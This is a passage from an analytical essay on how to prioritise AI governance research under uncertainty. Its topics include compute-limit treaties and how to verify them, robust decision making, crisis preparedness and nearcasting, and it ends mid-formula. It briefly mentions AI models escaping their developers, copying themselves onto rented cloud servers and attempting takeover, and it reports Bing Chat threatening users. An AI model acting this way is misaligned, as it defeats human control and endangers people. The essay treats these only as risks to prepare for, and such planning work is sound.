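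This produces about 400 questions, some of which are useful in several scenarios. Trends in the amount of compute required for advanced AI matter in all four scenarios. Ways to monitor known chips matter in three, because a US project or a sabotage standoff would also depend on knowing what others are doing. The question of how the United States could turn an AI lead into dominance matters in only two.

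Barnett and Scher call every scenario except the Off Switch reckless and set their priorities accordingly. They list the assumptions behind that view, including that alignment is hard, that a lasting international halt is politically possible, and that defensive technology will often be too weak. A reader who rejects these assumptions would rank the questions differently but could still use many of them.

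They also admit that plans for an Off Switch "currently don't have a concrete goal". They therefore give high priority to a detailed design, since nobody can work back from a vague end state.

### Working back from a limit on training

Six months later, their team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. That limit is about a quarter of what it took to train R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

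Neither government would keep to such a limit for long unless it could tell whether the other was cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this problem into checking a country's declared uses of chips and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The draft treaty also contains a research ban, which brings the number of conditions to four.

| What must be true | Who could check | What researchers can study now |
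|---|---|---|
| Governments know where the existing chips are and where new ones go | Inspectors, police and intelligence agencies, with records from chip makers | How many chips would be hard to find; how a chip could prove its location |
| Declared chips do only what their owners say | Inspectors, and devices that both sides have examined | How to recognise a disguised training run; how much power a given task should use |
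| There is no large hidden collection of chips | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | How long a country would need to build a secret data centre |
| New algorithms don't undo the limit | Interviewers, whistleblowers and investigators with search warrants | Which research needs enough compute for inspectors to notice |

For the second condition, inspectors could keep accounts of chip time:

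unverified chip-hours = (chips × hours) − verified chip-hours

The data centre passes if the unverified chip-hours are too few for an illegal run. Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for Nvidia's H100. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of them. If the owner spread the illegal run over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of that year's chip-hours.

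The draft treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 50 hidden groups of 16 could reach it in a month if they could train together without losing efficiency. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect such distributed training to improve. This is one reason they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres.

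They think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if given access. Most other methods need years of research first. One idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip to check what the chip is doing, and they estimate one version could be ready in less than two years. Another is to put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run existing AI systems for users but would be of little use in a large training run.

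Baker and colleagues similarly find that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Monitoring through the chips themselves, or through sensors and network taps attached to them, could give more detailed evidence. Cheats could probably get around these methods today, so Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for independent teams to try to break them.

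The fourth condition led to a newer study. If better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, a fixed limit on compute gradually becomes less effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore lists 28 possible ways to check that countries aren't doing forbidden research, including reviews of training code. Some aren't ready, and Scher thinks some may prove undesirable. The study is good evidence for working backwards, because the draft treaty showed where a limit on compute alone would leave a gap.

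This treaty may still not be the right one. Its drafters warn that new methods of developing AI could make it less effective, much as Dafoe would predict. Baker and colleagues also note that verifying a country's compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer.

### Long chains and shared steps

A treaty like this needs at least five things to go right. Leaders have to take the risk seriously, the United States and China have to agree, governments have to find the chips, inspectors have to monitor their use, and the ban on research has to hold. If each has a 60 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 8 per cent, the same as for the imagined blueprint in the previous section. The real chance may be lower, since Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.

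But these steps probably aren't independent. Suppose there is an even chance of an AI accident so frightening that each step becomes 90 per cent likely, while without it each is only 30 per cent likely. The average for each step is still 60 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30

or nearly four times as high. Scher and Thiergart describe another link between the steps, which is that good verification could make governments more willing to sign an agreement in the first place.

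Work on a single step is worth more if several end states need it. Its value is

V = q₁ · r₁ · d₁ + q₂ · r₂ · d₂ + …

where q is the chance that the world pursues a given end state, r is the chance that all the other steps towards it succeed, and d is how much the work raises the chance of this step. As an invented example, suppose the world has a 20 per cent chance of pursuing a moratorium, 30 per cent a state-led project and 50 per cent cooperative development. In each case, four other steps have to succeed at 60 per cent each, so r is 0.13. A project that raises one step from 60 to 80 per cent adds about 0.005 to the overall chance of success if only the moratorium needs that step, and 0.026 if all three do. Even if the shared project helped only half as much in each case, it would still be worth two and a half times as much as the specialised one.

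Some verification work would help with more than one end state. Scher and Thiergart note that many verification tools would also work for national regulation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans. Convergence Analysis also recommends that people without a preferred end state do work that serves several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening governance organisations. If there is little such work to do, it suggests committing to one end state or a few compatible ones.

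Sometimes a step that helps with one end state harms another, so d is negative. Even cybersecurity can have this problem, because a standoff based on threats of sabotage requires companies to keep terrorists out while leaving rival governments able to see, and if necessary disrupt, what they are building. Barnett and Scher therefore ask whether some security measures could be harmful.

### When experts disagree about the goals

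This assumes that people can agree on at least some steps, but Muehlhauser had found very little agreement even on those. His employer, Open Philanthropy, commissioned a survey to help. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it had reason to consider knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, and 107 replied.

The survey asked respondents for their theory of victory and their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. It also listed 53 intermediate goals and asked how respondents would feel about funding for each.

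A summary of the results is available only on request and with rules about sharing it, so there is no public figure for how far the respondents agreed. The sample also covers only one part of the field. A member of the survey team later warned that the list may seem to have odd gaps because it predates ChatGPT. But public evidence of disagreement is easy to find elsewhere. For example, the US national project that Barnett and Scher call reckless has prominent supporters.

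Some critics reply that a survey is the wrong way to find goals. They would start from an end such as human survival, identify the main barriers to it, gather information on what governments and companies could do about them, and ask others to criticize the resulting ideas. The most valuable result would be a goal nobody had thought of. A survey mainly collects opinions on goals already listed, even if it invites suggestions, and a popular goal can still be a bad one. The critics accept that a survey can show people in a field what their colleagues think.

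Votes can't show whether a goal is good, and careful argument won't necessarily lead people to agree either. Working back from a safe end state, someone who thinks alignment is easy and China would break any treaty may conclude that America needs a larger lead, while someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible may conclude that the world needs a verified halt. If both write out their reasoning, they can at least see that they disagree about alignment and about China, and look for evidence on each. If a poll asked them only whether they supported export controls, they might appear to agree.

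## Prefer work that holds up in many futures

Two people who disagree about alignment and China can still agree on what to do this year if they find work that would be useful whichever of them is right. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend a method called robust decision making for deep uncertainty. It is a way to search for such work, though the work may not be the best choice in any single future.

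### How a water agency tested its plan

The search starts with a list of options, often including the plan people already have. Analysts generate hundreds or thousands of futures by varying the assumptions in a computer model, and work out how each option would do in each one. They then look for the conditions in which an option fails, and revise the option to remove the weakness. They also choose signposts in advance, which are observable developments that would be reasons to reconsider the plan.

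*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005, the agency wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. Two years later, analysts from RAND, an American research organisation, began testing the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the price of imported water, and how far the agency met its own targets for recycling and groundwater. The agency counted the plan as a failure if it cost at least 20 per cent more than expected, including the cost of shortages. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

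The analysts had varied six factors and found that the plan failed when three changes coincided: rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of it reached the underground reservoirs, and climate change affected imports more than expected. Otherwise the plan did reasonably well. So the agency could keep the same first steps, compare supply with demand every five years, and take further measures if the gap grew past a set size. That change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and storage at the start, which reduced the failures to 25.

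The researcher with the imagined chip-smuggling study could go through the same steps on paper. Her study fails in futures where China makes good chips or can copy American models without many chips. She could revise it to cover how inspectors might trace a chip from the factory to a data centre, which would help with a treaty or national rules. Her signpost might be a Chinese company selling large numbers of chips as good as the ones America won't export. If that happened, she would drop the part about smuggling.

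### One forecast or many

The more common method is to agree on a forecast and then choose the option with the highest expected value under it. Lempert and colleagues accept that this works well when the forecast is accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the options, or put too much trust in a forecast that turns out wrong. Lempert (2025) makes the same complaint about climate policy in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, and thinks the search for predictions there can even be dangerous.

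A dispute about terrorism insurance shows how much one assumption can matter. In 2007, the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered insurers against very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this compensation from 0 to 100 per cent of losses, along with 16 other unknowns. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and that almost any level of compensation above zero would have changed the two agencies' answer.

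This is a good argument for varying the assumptions, but a weaker one against using probabilities. The two agencies could have assigned a probability to each level of compensation and might well have reached RAND's conclusion that way.

### Regret in three futures

The two methods can also recommend different things. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a research group can spend its year drafting a treaty, writing security policy for a world of rivalry between the United States and China, or helping governments build the capacity to evaluate and monitor AI systems. Each project's payoff depends on whether the two countries cooperate, whether they become open rivals, or whether AI spreads so slowly that neither matters much yet.

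An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available there:

regret(a, s) = highest payoff in s − payoff of a in s

In the table, the regret stands in brackets after each payoff.

| Project | Cooperation | Rivalry | Slow diffusion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10 (0) | 0 (8) | 1 (4) | 8 |
| Rivalry-focused security policy | 1 (9) | 8 (0) | 2 (3) | 9 |
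| Evaluation and monitoring capacity | 6 (4) | 5 (3) | 5 (0) | 4 |

A common rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. By this rule the group should work on capacity, even though treaty work would be better under cooperation and security policy would be better under rivalry.

Someone who trusts a forecast may choose differently. Let p be the probability of cooperation, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. Then

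EV(treaty) = 10p + 0 · (1 − p)/2 + 1 · (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + 9.5p

EV(capacity) = 6p + 5 · (1 − p)/2 + 5 · (1 − p)/2 = 5 + p

The treaty has the higher expected value if cooperation is more than about 53 per cent likely (8.5p > 4.5). By the same method, if the other two futures are equally likely, security policy has the higher expected value only when rivalry is more than about 57 per cent likely.

These thresholds show what people would have to believe to reject one option and choose another, which is the question Lempert and colleagues recommend asking. If half the group thinks the chance of cooperation is 10 per cent and the other half thinks it is 50, they can stop arguing, because building capacity is the better choice at both figures. A group that puts the chance at 60 per cent and drafts the treaty instead gains 0.6 if its estimate is correct, but loses almost 2, about three times as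 much, if the true figure is 30 per cent.

The hard part is estimating the payoffs. RAND had a working model of the water system, but nobody has a comparable model of what a draft treaty is worth under rivalry. People in AI governance mostly have to rely on their own judgment, and they may disagree about the payoffs as much as about the odds.

### What RAND counts as robust

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make such a judgement for AI policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Large language models did the primary drafting of this RAND study, and human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised it.

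The study divides policies into two kinds. Robust investments are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a technology quite different from today's. For a government, these include in-house technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only if AI arrives at a certain pace. For example, strict near-term safety requirements assume short timelines, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes longer ones. Sarma and colleagues want officials to say openly which assumption such a policy rests on and to plan when to revisit it.

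Most items on the robust list are ways to find things out and organise a response, much like the winning project in the invented table. But Sarma and colleagues argue for the list in general terms, without showing how each item would do in a range of modelled futures. Some items look less robust than others. For example, a forum for international coordination might achieve very little under open rivalry, when an evaluation team would be most in demand.

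The study warns against "trip wires", thresholds that automatically start a timeline-contingent policy when AI crosses them. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it difficult to define a threshold in advance, argue about what it means when AI reaches it, and can't foresee which response will suit the circumstances.

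Sarma and colleagues still want clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems that can complete multi-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off, but no law or ban would automatically follow.

A trigger that only requires people to reconsider is easy to ignore. The water agency's plan instead called for corrective measures whenever the gap between supply and demand passed a preset size. That was reasonable because the agency could measure the gap and already knew what would close it. Where AI policy meets both conditions, an automatic response may be reasonable too, such as requiring a company to report a stolen model within a day.

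### Preparing for crises nobody has predicted

Armed forces and disaster agencies can't know which emergency will come next, so many plan around capabilities. They list what they would need to do in a wide range of emergencies and check whether they can do it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies this approach to AI. As a warning, it cites the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

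In their method, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. They test each capability against four kinds of scenario: loss of control over AI, a seizure of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios that come to mind, they choose three yes-or-no features for each kind and look for a scenario that matches each combination. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anybody intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

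Raters then ask whether the capability would meet a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could provide it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Governments can use the same ratings differently. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might want only those that have no substitute.

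Mengesha and colleagues have so far tried this on a small scale. The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, but they rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice, and they don't put much weight on the resulting ranking. They judged that all but one of the 13 would need preparation before a crisis. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If a larger panel of experts found the same, a government could start on these two before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

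The method also suggests questions that a researcher could answer this year without a forecast. One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The researcher could find out who would detect this today, which agency would be in charge, and whether any official has the legal power to order a shutdown. The answers would be useful in many futures, although they would go out of date as laws and agencies changed.

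### When prevention fails

Capabilities like these matter because prevention sometimes fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that even 99 per cent reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. If safeguards had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous incident, and the incidents were independent, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50 per cent after 69 incidents. Mengesha accepts that prevention should still come first for existential risks, but thinks extra effort may now achieve more if it goes into preparing a response.

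The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as one in which a model escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would commit. The authority could then find gaps in the plans and conflicts between them before a crisis. The participants would not have to agree on how likely any scenario was.

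Mengesha doesn't run any scenarios through the registry, so its benefits are still hypothetical. Mengesha warns that the library might contain the wrong scenarios, that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that everyone might feel safer than they are. Regular exercises, which are part of even the simplest version of the proposal, would expose some empty promises.

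The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and make resilience a central aim of AI policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They oppose controls that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because society would then depend on those controls and might have few other defences if they failed. They would rather strengthen society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, for example through incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and AI tools for defending computer networks.

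Someone who expects superintelligence in three years could support all of these examples. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open models and more competition between developers, which they acknowledge might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That part of their programme is closer to a bet on slow progress than to a robust option.

### Rules that produce evidence

In their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from AGI, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them among a varied group of people who don't want governments to take far-reaching measures without strong evidence. The paper argues that some kinds of regulation would produce the missing evidence, so a lack of evidence is a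 reason to introduce them.

They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and requiring nutrition labels is the second. Poor evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it doesn't justify delaying a label, which costs much less and lets people see what they are eating.

Casper and colleagues expect the evidence to be biased without such rules, partly because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record can be misleading, as it was for the space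 shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for governments, including registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting security measures and shutdown procedures, reporting serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. None of the 15 depends on a particular theory of what will go wrong, so they appeal to someone looking for robust options. For example, a register of advanced models would help a government whether it later wanted a treaty or decided AI needed no special rules.

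One objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that several leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that reporting rules would lead to tighter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This reply is incomplete, because officials can also misread evidence or use it selectively. A report is also valuable only if someone competent reads it and could change a decision because of it. A government with three AI specialists may have to hire more before it introduces the fifteen kinds of paperwork.

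### Who chooses the futures?

All of this work depends on somebody's list of futures, and there is no correct list. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning for AI, cites the example of a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 factors produced 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues reduced these to four scenarios by surveying experts about how likely each factor's possible outcomes were. Their choice of scenarios therefore relied on forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to do without.

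An unbalanced list of scenarios can distort a country's preparations. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat. They admit that their own scenario library has the same problem in principle, because if every scenario counts equally, a danger that appears in ten scenarios gets ten times the weight of a danger that appears in one.

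Adding one future to the invented table can change the winner. Suppose a frightening accident could make both governments want a treaty within weeks. A finished draft would then be worth 20, monitoring capacity 8 and security policy 1. The largest regret for capacity rises from 4 to 12, while the treaty's stays at 8, so the treaty now wins. It would win even if the chance of the accident were one in a million, because the rule ignores probabilities. If the original three futures were equally likely, the treaty would have the highest expected value only if the accident's probability were above about 12 per cent.

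Another common rule counts the futures in which an option's regret stays below some limit. With a limit of 5, the treaty and capacity would tie, since each stays below it in three of the four futures. Anyone who calls an option robust should therefore say which futures and which rule they used. It is also sensible to ask people who dislike the option to add futures.

Probabilities are hard to avoid altogether. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so people will still have to decide which group is likelier. It therefore treats scenario planning as a way to find the questions that most need a forecast.

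### Bland options and large gains

A preference for robust options can also lead a group to choose a mediocre project. Suppose a series of general conferences that yields 3 in every future replaced capacity in the original three-future table. Its largest regret would be 7, compared with 8 for the treaty and 9 for the security policy, so a group that always minimised its largest regret would hold the conferences. But if the three futures are equally likely, the conferences have an expected value of 3, while the treaty and the security policy each have about 3.7.

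The pilot study of AI crises contains a less artificial example. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions, which had ranked near the top, qualified in only 4 per cent of the scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use rose to first place, with 32 per cent. A broadly useful capability may help a little in many crises without being enough to end any of them. The numbers are too preliminary to guide a budget, but a planner who looked only at breadth could miss the capability that matters most in the worst cases.

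A field can partly avoid this by dividing its researchers between capacity and the treaty. Suppose it has nine researchers and, for simplicity, each adds the same amount. If eight work on capacity and one drafts the treaty, the largest regret falls from 4 to about 3.6, and the field has someone who knows the treaty if cooperation becomes possible. An individual researcher might reasonably choose the treaty if enough other people were already working on capacity.

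Robust preparations also take time. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. An evaluation agency that takes four years to build would be of little use if the main decisions are made in two, even if it would be useful in slower futures. People who think such short timelines are likely should check when each project would start to be useful before they call it robust.

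## Concentrate on decisions expected soon

Someone who expects the main decisions within a few years can set aside most possible futures and study one in which advanced AI arrives while today's companies, officials and laws are still in place. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, called this approach nearcasting. A nearcast tries to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that the rest of the world is much as it is now. He adapted the term from nowcasting, as when the news site FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if it were held that day, which is easier than predicting the result months ahead.

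### What a nearcast can answer

Like Muehlhauser, Karnofsky found it hard to tell which actions would help, and he hoped to make progress by specifying most of the details of one future.

His nearcast is about an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its AI by trial and error, with people rating what it does, and nobody knows much about what happens inside it. The company can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one.

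With those details fixed, Karnofsky can ask which safety measures Magma could take in the time it has, and how likely they are to work. He can also ask when Magma should release a system if it is unsure how safe the system is and how close its rivals are, and what an international agency should do meanwhile. The researcher with the chip-smuggling study could similarly ask which current official could close the loophole, under which law, and with how many inspectors.

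Karnofsky sees a nearcast as a starting point. Once people know what would be best in today's world, they can ask how the future is likely to differ. He also thinks that preparation is especially valuable if AI arrives soon, because there will be little time to react. People can repeat the exercise every few years to see how their conclusions change. He doesn't consider this a good way to learn, but he thinks it is better than most of the alternatives.

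He concedes that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. His scenario also implies a very sudden change, since the world is still familiar a year before transformative AI. He thinks the real transition will probably be slower, but he uses the sudden version because one large decision is easier to picture than the twentieth in a series of small ones. One reader objected to the name "nearcast" because election and weather models have a track record and nearcasts have none.

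How familiar the world looks when human-level AI arrives depends on what AI changes first. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from the research group Forethought, compares several paths. On one, AI speeds up AI research before it changes much else, so human-level AI arrives while governments still work much as they do now. Preparing to automate safety research then seems especially important, and preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worthwhile. On another path, AI transforms the economy first. By the time human-level AI arrives, AI is a much bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. A study of today's regulators would be useful on the first path but badly out of date on the second.

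### Four plans for different amounts of political will

Even if AI arrives soon, the outcome depends on how hard people try to make it safe. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, described four plans for different levels of political will. The levels also differ in how much time and effort a developer can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. The last column of the table gives an example of a governance question that each plan raises.

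| Plan | Who is trying to reduce the risk | Margin for safety | A question for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | Large, because rivals slow down too | How would each side check the other, and who could end the slowdown? |
| B | The US government, by protecting American companies' lead | The lead that the government can secure | What should companies have to do with the extra time? |
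| C | The leading company, with little government help | The company's own lead | Who in the company could order a delay if investors objected? |
| D | A handful of people inside each company | Very small | Which laws would protect employees who report a danger? |

Plan D is roughly today's world, according to *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. A researcher who followed nearcasting strictly would therefore prepare mainly for Plan D. *Ten people on the inside* recommends developing safety techniques that work on a low budget. It also suggests that if the leading company is irresponsible, careful companies further behind should perhaps do research the leader could adopt.

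Other people are working on Plan A in detail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread AI development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

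One governance question the plan raises is whether AI research should be public. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that someone would publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearance and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the method, and either could secretly use it. One of the plan's authors added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A lawyer or a former arms inspector could make progress on this question now, without knowing whether the two countries will sign a deal.

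Greenblatt also estimated how much political will matters. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A, and later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent. These are one person's judgements, and the revision reduces the estimated benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A by almost a third.

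The essay objects that the plans treat political will as fixed, when people can try to increase it. Its author acknowledges running an organisation that does this. The effects of safety work and campaigning can at least be compared. If Plan D has a 50 per cent chance of happening, a safety measure that lowers the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44 per cent would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point. On Greenblatt's later figures, a campaign would achieve about the same reduction by making Plan A 2 percentage points more likely and Plan D 2 points less likely, but nobody knows which is easier.

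### Why a less likely future can come first

Someone can concentrate on the near future without thinking it is the most likely one. What matters is the probability of a future multiplied by leverage, which is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome there:

priority = probability × leverage

In this invented example, a short-timeline future has a probability of 0.25 and a longer-timeline future has a probability of 0.75. A year's work would change the outcome by 4 units in the short-timeline future and by 1 unit in the longer one. Multiplying probability by change gives 1.0 and 0.75, so the short-timeline future gets priority even though it is less likely. The ranking reverses if the work would change the short-timeline outcome by less than 3 units. At 2 units, the product is 0.5.

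If the short future has a probability of 10 per cent, work aimed at it needs nine times the leverage of work aimed at the longer one to break even. At 40 per cent, it needs one and a half times. Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ enough that sensible people can fall on either side of the break-even point.

The example assumes that work for one future is useless in the other, which is rarely true. Some people who favour short-timeline work argue that it transfers well to slower futures, and that work for slower futures transfers less well to fast ones. Suppose a project designed for the short future would achieve half as much in the longer one as a project designed for that, and the reverse figure is a fifth. The totals are then

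short-timeline project: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.375

longer-timeline project: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95

and the break-even leverage falls from 3 to just under 2. A good deal therefore depends on the project. An engineer who works out how to inspect today's data centres learns things that would also help in 2040. But a programme that interests school pupils in AI policy would produce hardly any experts by the end of 2027.

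### Does a short timeline really offer more leverage?

People often argue that work has more impact if it prepares for short AI timelines, because few others are preparing for them and because the higher risk of an AI takeover leaves more risk to reduce. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note, takes both points seriously but finds important ones on the other side. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

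Longer timelines give people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's people, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But other people's resources would grow too, so each person's contribution might matter less.

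The value of preventing a takeover also depends on what happens afterwards:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

If a dictator seizes power after humanity has avoided an AI takeover, much of the benefit is lost. Two of the note's authors separately estimated the second factor by multiplying together the chances of avoiding each such failure.

| AI research fully automated by | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
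|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two authors' figures for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, but comparing the dates depends only on the ratios within each column. Leaving aside how likely each date is, on the first author's figures someone should favour 2027 over 2035 if they could reduce takeover risk at least 29 per cent more in the earlier scenario. On the second author's figures, they would need to reduce it at least 54 per cent more.

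Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because a young field can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours 2045, because a world with more time is more likely to survive to benefit from the work.

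The authors admit that they might have ranked 2027 highest on another day. Their note is better evidence that the answer depends on the person and the project than for any particular number. It neither supports nor rules out the factor of four in the invented example.

Crowding could also reduce that factor, because short timelines will not stay neglected if everyone accepts that they are neglected and starts working on them. With the square-root returns used earlier for the ten researchers, the first person to prepare for the short future adds 1.0 to the expected value. The second adds only about 0.41, which is less than the 0.75 added by the first person to prepare for the longer future. The field should then put about 64 per cent of its people on the short future and 36 per cent on the longer one. *Broad Timelines* also favours a portfolio, but does not include such a calculation.

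Short deadlines are also a problem. If a project has only a 70 per cent chance of being ready in time, its leverage falls from 4 to 2.8, just below the original break-even point. The head of CeSIA admits that his organisation made mistakes and was too slow when Anthropic's Mythos model drew officials' attention to AI in 2026.

Even a finished study may not reach anyone who can use it. Forethought expects people in AI safety to have more influence on short timelines, because many of them work at or with the leading companies. They would probably have less access to a project run by the US government, and less still to one in China. But a researcher without such connections may have no say in a company's decisions, and governments aren't necessarily more open. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on the European Commission's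 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023: 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. If our researcher has an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time and a 50 per cent chance of getting a hearing, her leverage falls from 4 to 1.6. A longer timeline would give her more time to finish and to get to know people who could use her work. Before she concentrates on the near future, she should be able to name someone who would read it.

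### What it costs to prepare too early

So far, the only downside of a project considered here has been the year a researcher spends on it. A government that acts on short timelines may impose much larger burdens on other people. Sarma and colleagues present both sides of the common argument that governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much.

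If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may respond chaotically, and a country could fall behind rivals with a more coherent strategy. If transformative AI arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared in the 2020s has apparently only hired technical staff and bought evaluation equipment early, and it can use both in the meantime.

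On the other side, money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present problems or useful applications of AI. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and can obstruct open-source developers and defensive uses of AI. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Sarma and colleagues warn that officials easily underrate these harms because they are spread out and appear slowly, while a disaster is vivid. They add that people could use the asymmetry argument to justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

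A simple condition shows where the argument can go wrong. A precaution is worth its cost C if

p · d · H > C

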